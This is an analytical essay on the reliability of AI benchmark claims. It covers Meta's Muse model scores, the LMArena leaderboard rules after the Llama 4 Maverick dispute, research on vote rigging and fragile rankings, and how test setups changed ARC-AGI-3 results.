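Scale AI is not independent of Meta, which owns almost half of it, and Wang founded it. The other four scores come from organisations without such a tie. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports another outside test, run at the same xhigh setting after Meta gave the company access before the release. The model scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, eight points above the first Muse Spark but behind several rivals, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

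Meta also explains how it chose its competitors' scores. For coding tasks and agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, it used the scores competitors had published and ran its own tests only where there were none. On most other benchmarks it used the higher of the competitor's own figure and Meta's measurement, which favors the competitors. Meta warns, however, that its testing software may not suit other companies' models, so its measurements of them could be too low.

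Some of Meta's smaller disclosures cover what it left unexplained with Llama 4. In one exercise, Meta asked copies of the model to comment on real conversations with users. It says those results came from an earlier checkpoint because it had not yet released version 1.1. For Humanity's Last Exam with web tools, it lists sites it blocked, presumably because the questions and answers circulate there. It also notes that some scores on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, changed slightly from its previous report after it corrected the grading.

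In the report, Meta legitimately uses different models for different tests. It defines three configurations: Muse Spark 1.1 without the surrounding safety filters, a "System" configuration with them, and a "Helpful" variant that was never trained to refuse dangerous requests. Meta uses the "Helpful" variant to estimate the most harm the model could do, since a model that refuses questions about weapons would seem less knowledgeable than it is. Few readers would call this fudging, because Meta names each configuration and explains its purpose.

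Meta doesn't specify whether system-level filters were active when it ran the general benchmarks on Muse Spark 1.1. It defines "Muse Spark 1.1" as the model without those filters, but it ran the benchmarks through its API, and the version it offers developers there has them. The filters would seldom affect a programming problem, so they are unlikely to have changed the scores much.

Meta's disclosure did not prevent complaints about its method for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model performs by typing commands. Meta had capped each task at six processor cores and 8 GB of memory. GodelNumbering, a commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to have worked at Meta, said that the result should be disqualified because the benchmark sets its own limits for each task, and no task allows six cores and only eight tasks allow 8 GB. More computing power can help because some tasks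 involve training a small neural network or building software within a time limit.

Other commenters doubted that exceeding the limits made much difference. One pointed out that Anthropic had also exceeded them and found no significant effect from moderate increases. GodelNumbering replied that the newer version of the benchmark had fixed the faults that once justified exceeding the limits. Nobody in the discussion had run the model under the stricter limits, so the size of any advantage is unknown. GodelNumbering could make the complaint because Meta had published the limits it used.

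### The dispute over Muse Wonder

Critics raised broader objections three months later. On 12 October 2026, Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and claimed "state-of-the-art performance" on personal and professional tasks for agents. One of the most striking results was on SWE-Marathon, which tests models on software projects that take hours. 虎嗅网's *花了几百亿美金，但扎克伯格的AI翻身仗栽在一盏灯上* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives Meta's figures as 57.5 for Wonder Full, 46.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

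BridgeMind, a community of developers, then asked Muse Wonder to program a three-dimensional lava lamp with a transparent glass case, moving lava and realistic lighting. The model produced a red cylinder, according to 郑 (2026), *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀*, on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. BridgeMind accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", meaning training a model so heavily for benchmarks that it scores well on them but performs badly elsewhere. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, commented only "Hmm".

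Wang conceded the failure, explaining that the team had not explicitly trained the model for 3D demonstrations and perhaps should have. He encouraged developers to try coding with it themselves. In its model card, Meta had also listed visual and spatial reasoning, especially in 3D, as a known weakness.

The lamp is poor evidence of benchmaxxing. It was a single task, and BridgeMind gave it to the standard Muse Wonder, whereas some of the most prominent scores belonged to Wonder Full. As 郑 points out, code for a 3D scene can run without errors and still produce the wrong picture, so an agent has to look at the result and correct it. Ordinary software tests wouldn't reveal the mistake. A model could fail at this without having been overtrained on any benchmark.

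Meta had tried to measure the problem that BridgeMind alleged. In its announcement, it compared Wonder Full with an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks similar to those it had focused on in training and on tasks it had not focused on. It reported that Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the earlier model's trend would predict. But 郑 questions how unfamiliar those tasks were. An unknown software project still requires much the same skills as the projects in training, while a lava lamp also requires a grasp of shape, material and light. Meta's average could therefore be correct even if the model does badly on tasks like the lava lamp.

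The complaint about SWE-Marathon is stronger. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and helps it recover from errors. Meta's model card shows that GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the harness varied along with the model. A good harness can raise a score considerably, for example by condensing thousands of lines of error messages into the few that matter. Meta had another reason to expect an advantage from its own software. When it released Muse Spark 1.2, it said in a passage Willison quotes that it had trained the model together with its coding agent, Muse Code, so that the two would work best as a pair.

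Testing each model in its maker's harness is defensible because many programmers use the models that way. The scores then compare complete products, and readers are mistaken only if they attribute the whole difference to the models' intelligence. Meta disclosed the arrangement, but readers can't tell this from a single number in a table.

Wonder Full also leads SWE-Marathon's official leaderboard, but by less than in Meta's own results. It has 53.1% there, 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Differences in harness, settings or luck could account for the 4.4-point difference between the official score and Meta's. No such comparison is possible for MemoryBench, another test that Meta highlighted, because the benchmark is Meta's own.

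Muse Wonder most resembles Llama 4 in its availability. PyTorchKR reports that the two Wonder models between them came first on seven of the 14 rows in Meta's table, mostly because of Wonder Full. But the API offers only the standard model, which beats all three competitors on just four rows. Anyone who builds a product on the API after reading the top scores will get a weaker model than expected, as people did when they downloaded Maverick.

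The resemblance is limited, though. Meta lists Wonder Full under its own name, separately from the standard model, and anyone who subscribes to Muse Code at $50 a month or more can use it, whereas nobody outside Meta could obtain the experimental Maverick. The complaints about the lamp, the harness and the processor limits concern how well a score predicts performance in other conditions, not unreleased models. But Meta's move to closed models has made its scores harder to check, since outsiders can test only what Meta's servers provide at the time.

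## How LMArena, researchers and other developers responded

LeCun's remark about the scores drew press coverage in January 2026, but no evaluation researcher, rival developer or LMArena executive appears to have responded publicly. By then LMArena had rewritten its rules, partly because of Llama 4, and researchers were arguing more about the leaderboard than about Meta.

Reporters mostly treated the remark as an insider confirming an old story. The Decoder wrote that the practice "came out almost immediately after Llama 4's release", and Slashdot and remio both used "Confirms" in their headlines. None of the three doubted LeCun's account. That was reasonable for the LMArena entry, because Meta had admitted in April 2025 that it used a different version, but premature for the standard benchmarks, because nobody had established that Meta used several models there.

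Fast Company's article, in the extract on Briefly, linked LeCun's remark to independent testers' attempts to verify Meta's claims. It said many of the testers "found that their results didn't align with Meta's". But the poor results came largely from tests that Meta had not reported, so there was little discrepancy for LeCun's remark to explain.

### LMArena's rules before and after Llama 4

LMArena's rules on unreleased models date from March 2024, when the site was still an academic project. LMSYS (2024) restricted the public leaderboard to models that other people could download, use through an API or use as a service such as a chatbot. Developers could also test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMSYS would then give the developer the rating privately and remove the model from the site.

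By that standard, LMArena should not have put the experimental Maverick on the public leaderboard, because Meta had not released it. LMArena may have expected Meta to release it, which would explain its later complaint about Meta's "interpretation" of the policy, or it may have changed the rule's wording by April 2025. The 2024 rule covered what LMArena listed, not what developers could submit or advertise, which helps explain how The Verge could find that Meta had broken no explicit rule.

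LMArena said in April 2025 that it was updating its policies because of Meta's entry (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the listing rules in a mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* still did not require developers to release the same model they had tested. The main additions were about openness. LMArena stated that every developer could test several variants, promised a public list of retired models, and committed to publishing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025. It had previously shared 20% of its vote data.

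By 30 April 2026, the date on its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, LMArena had been renamed Arena and had added a rule that a model ranked shortly before its release must be identical to the version the public will get. The developer must confirm this in writing and announce that the release will follow within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

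Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer version of the rules, keeps this requirement and adds that a model must be available worldwide. It also drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt for their entries. Arena hasn't explicitly said that it has withdrawn that option, but doing so would remove another way for an entry to differ from what customers get.

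Under the current rules, Meta could get the experimental Maverick ranked before release only by promising in writing to release that same version. It could avoid the problem by releasing both versions and letting Arena rank each under its own name. However, the only penalty is removal from the leaderboard, so a company could still advertise a score on launch day and lose the listing a week later, when most people who saw the announcement have stopped paying attention. Developers can also still tune a model for voters' tastes, as long as they release the result.

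In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena also promised to account for luck in private testing. If more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark a score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. The label appeared on 18 September 2025 under the name "preliminary", according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It covers any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tested. But LMArena no longer commits to 2,000 votes and now removes the label after "enough fresh votes".

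The label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. With 27 identical versions, luck alone would be expected to inflate the best score by 16 points. If Arena pools old and new votes, 2,000 new votes only halve that excess, and 6,000 reduce it to 4 points. Arena could avoid the problem by counting only votes cast after the release, once there are enough. It can evidently recalculate scores this way, because in July 2026 it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since July 1.

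### What became of the five recommendations

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena for five changes, which they called urgent and easy to make. LMArena has fully adopted one, a list of retired models.

| Recommendation | Arena's present practice | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Publishes the scores of public models; gives private results only to the developer | In part |
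| Limit each developer's private variants, for example to three at a time | Allows several, as far as its system can cope | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Retires models for reasons such as age, price and availability | No |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Chooses public models roughly evenly and reweights the votes | In part |
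| List every retired model | Has promised a public list since June 2025 | Yes |

The list filled a gap in the record. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had stopped using 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. Open-weight and open-source models made up 64% of those dropped without announcement. Arena's current retirement criteria don't mention licenses, but they could still affect open models more often, which the recommendation was meant to prevent.

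The ban on withholding scores matters most for a case like Maverick's. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score, good or bad. With private variants, the developer still sees every score and can leave the bad ones unpublished. LMArena's argument that testing helps companies find their best model supports allowing private tests more than it supports keeping their number secret. Arena's rules do not provide for printing beside each score how many variants the developer tried. Doing so would let readers judge how much selection may have raised the score, and companies could go on testing as before.

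Arena limits private models as a group. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Private models can therefore fill at most one of the two places in the other 80% of battles, or 40% of all places. But Arena sets no fixed share for each company, so one developer with dozens of variants could take most of that 40%.

LMArena has partly addressed the complaint that it samples some companies' models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that on some days up to 34% of battles involved models from Google or OpenAI, ten times the highest rate for a small nonprofit developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They wanted LMArena to return to a method its founders had proposed, which favors pairs of models whose ratings are still uncertain. Instead, since July 2025, LMArena has given less weight to battles between models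 that meet often. This keeps frequently sampled models from dominating the calculation, but it also widens the margins of error and produces more ties in the ranking. It doesn't change the fact that a company whose models appear more often collects more of the users' requests and can train on them, which was also part of the complaint.

### A leaderboard with customers

In 2024, LMSYS answered a question about conflicts of interest by saying that the project was funded by gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits with "no strings attached".

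Investors continued to fund LMArena after the Llama 4 dispute. It became a company in April 2025, the month of the dispute, and raised a $100 million seed round in May. Its primary customers are AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, according to Zhang's *LMArena* (2025), a profile for an investment research site. LMArena launched its first paid product that September. On 7 January 2026, five days after LeCun's interview appeared, The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) reported that LMArena had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

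Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Arena's annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025. Sacra infers from this rapid growth that the early revenue came from a few large customers, mainly leading AI developers and big enterprises. If so, Arena has a strong commercial reason not to publish the scores of failed model variants, because doing so would upset a handful of the companies whose models it ranks.

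Describing LMArena's business, Zhang writes that its private testing "helps labs select top-performing candidates from dozens of internal options". Zhang means this as praise, but it also fairly describes what Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to restrict. It isn't clear how much developers pay for anonymous tests on the public site, as opposed to separate private evaluations. Either way, a strict limit on variants would make LMArena less useful to its best customers.

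TechCrunch put the objection to LMArena's funding in a headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, which Briefly reproduced. LMArena answers in the Briefly piece that it has "structural neutrality". In a post introducing its platform, LMArena based its claim to fairness on common rules: it ranks only publicly released models with longer-term support, and publishes the score of any tested model that its developer later releases. It also publishes its ranking software so that outsiders can check the calculation.

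That is a good answer to the suspicion that Arena might quietly add points for a customer, but only if outsiders can get the votes as well as the software. In its mid-2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes used for the public leaderboard, but its 2026 rules mention only "a fraction of the data collected". Arena may still be publishing every relevant vote, since it collects a lot of data that never affects the leaderboard, but its policy no longer commits it to doing so.

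Open data also can't resolve the complaint about private testing, because Arena withholds those results. Zhang doesn't accuse LMArena of favoring a paying customer, and calls trust in its neutrality a "strategic imperative". If people stopped believing the leaderboard, it would be worth little to the companies at the top of it. This gives Arena a reason to prevent scandals like Maverick's, but less reason to restrict practices that its customers like and the public can't see.

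### How few votes can change a ranking

Researchers have found that a leaderboard based on votes is fragile even when every developer enters the model it sells. Someone who wants to promote a model, for example, can try to recognize its answers despite the anonymous labels and vote for it every time. This is slow, because the site had more than 190 models and any given model appeared in only about 1% of new battles.

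Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a much faster method. LMArena estimates all its ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rank, for example by lowering the rating of a rival just above it. The attacker can therefore use every battle. The researchers added rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones and recalculated the ratings. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank, and five hundred would be only about 0.03% of the total.

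These experiments used past votes. An attacker on the live site would also have to get past its checks on suspicious users, so a real attack would probably be harder. Min and colleagues tested several defenses and concluded that the problem needed more work. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) was published after its researchers had told LMArena about a similar attack in August 2024 and helped develop protections. In September 2025, LMArena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

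A few votes can also change a ranking without any fraud. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examines how leaving out a small number of votes affects the top places on Chatbot Arena and on leaderboards for images, web design, search and longer conversations. It finds the rankings similarly fragile on all of them.

The rating formula shows why this is possible. A model with 3,000 votes and a one-point lead over opponents of average strength should win about 50.14% of its battles, or roughly four more than half. Removing nine of its wins would erase the lead. When the top models are only a point or two apart, their order is close to meaningless, and companies that advertise first place often hold it by only a few votes.

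Maverick's case is different because the gap between its two versions was about 145 points. In the same example, someone would have to remove nearly 1,200 of the model's 3,000 votes to erase a lead that large. Close rankings on LMArena are fragile, which is a good reason to ignore small differences, but that fragility can't explain why one version of Maverick came second and the other 32nd.

LMArena also made corrections of its own. In July 2025 it tightened its limit on how often identical requests count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also tightened its filter for conversations in which a visitor tries to find out a model's name. Limiting duplicates should slightly reduce the benefit of training a model on old requests from the site, since Singh and colleagues had found that many were repeated word for word.

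Arena later corrected its scores for two effects on how people vote. From March 2026, it turned a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two. Voters in these battles tended to favor the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to its regression, as it does for length and formatting, so that models no longer gain points from either effect.

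Arena's votes still measure users' taste. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, The Decoder quoted a researcher who had noticed small models "with little to no real-world knowledge" near the top of the ranking. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, relies less on taste. It uses signals such as whether people download the files a model makes, have to try again or express disapproval, so a cheerful tone and emojis should help less there. Developers can tune their models for those signals too, and Arena revised two of them in the autumn because they gave too little credit to models that made fewer mistakes.

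### Naming the version and the test setup

Many entries on Arena now have names that specify a date, a level of reasoning effort or the software that ran the model, such as "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)" from May 2026. In December 2025, LMArena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to describe the variant more exactly. Meta's two Wonder models have separate entries on the agent leaderboard.

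Precise model names help, but they would not have prevented the confusion over Maverick, because LMArena already displayed the tested model's precise name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The confusion arose when Meta used that model's score to promote a different one. Whenever a company repeats a score, it should name the model tested and describe the test setup.

OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can affect a score. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. These results come from ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, and are quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also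 reported that the perfect score depended on the special setup.

The two setups use the same model weights but differ in what they carry forward. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize began reporting both after a dispute with OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test had made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look far weaker than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explained that the model had scored only 7.8% because the test discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it left out settings specific to one company to keep comparisons fair.

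Both sides had a point, since a common setup compares models on equal terms and a company's own setup shows what its customers will normally get. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the ARC Prize leaderboard would show both kinds of result, clearly labeled. ARC Prize explained that the two kinds of result answer different questions, and didn't mention Llama 4.

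Even with the labels, anyone can still quote the higher number alone. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cited a score of 99.9% to declare the start of the AGI era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in all areas. The standard setup gave 62.7%. But ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, so reporters could point out the difference at once. With Maverick, outsiders had to wait six days for LMArena to rank the released version.

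ARC Prize also published the score at every level of reasoning effort, which brings out a further difference between those two headline figures. Three of the six levels are enough to see it:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Each figure is the best result for its setup, so the 62.7% comes from the "max" effort level and the 99.9% from "high". When both setups use the same level, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Picking the best level makes a large difference to the standard score but hardly affects the adapted score, which is above 96% at all six levels.
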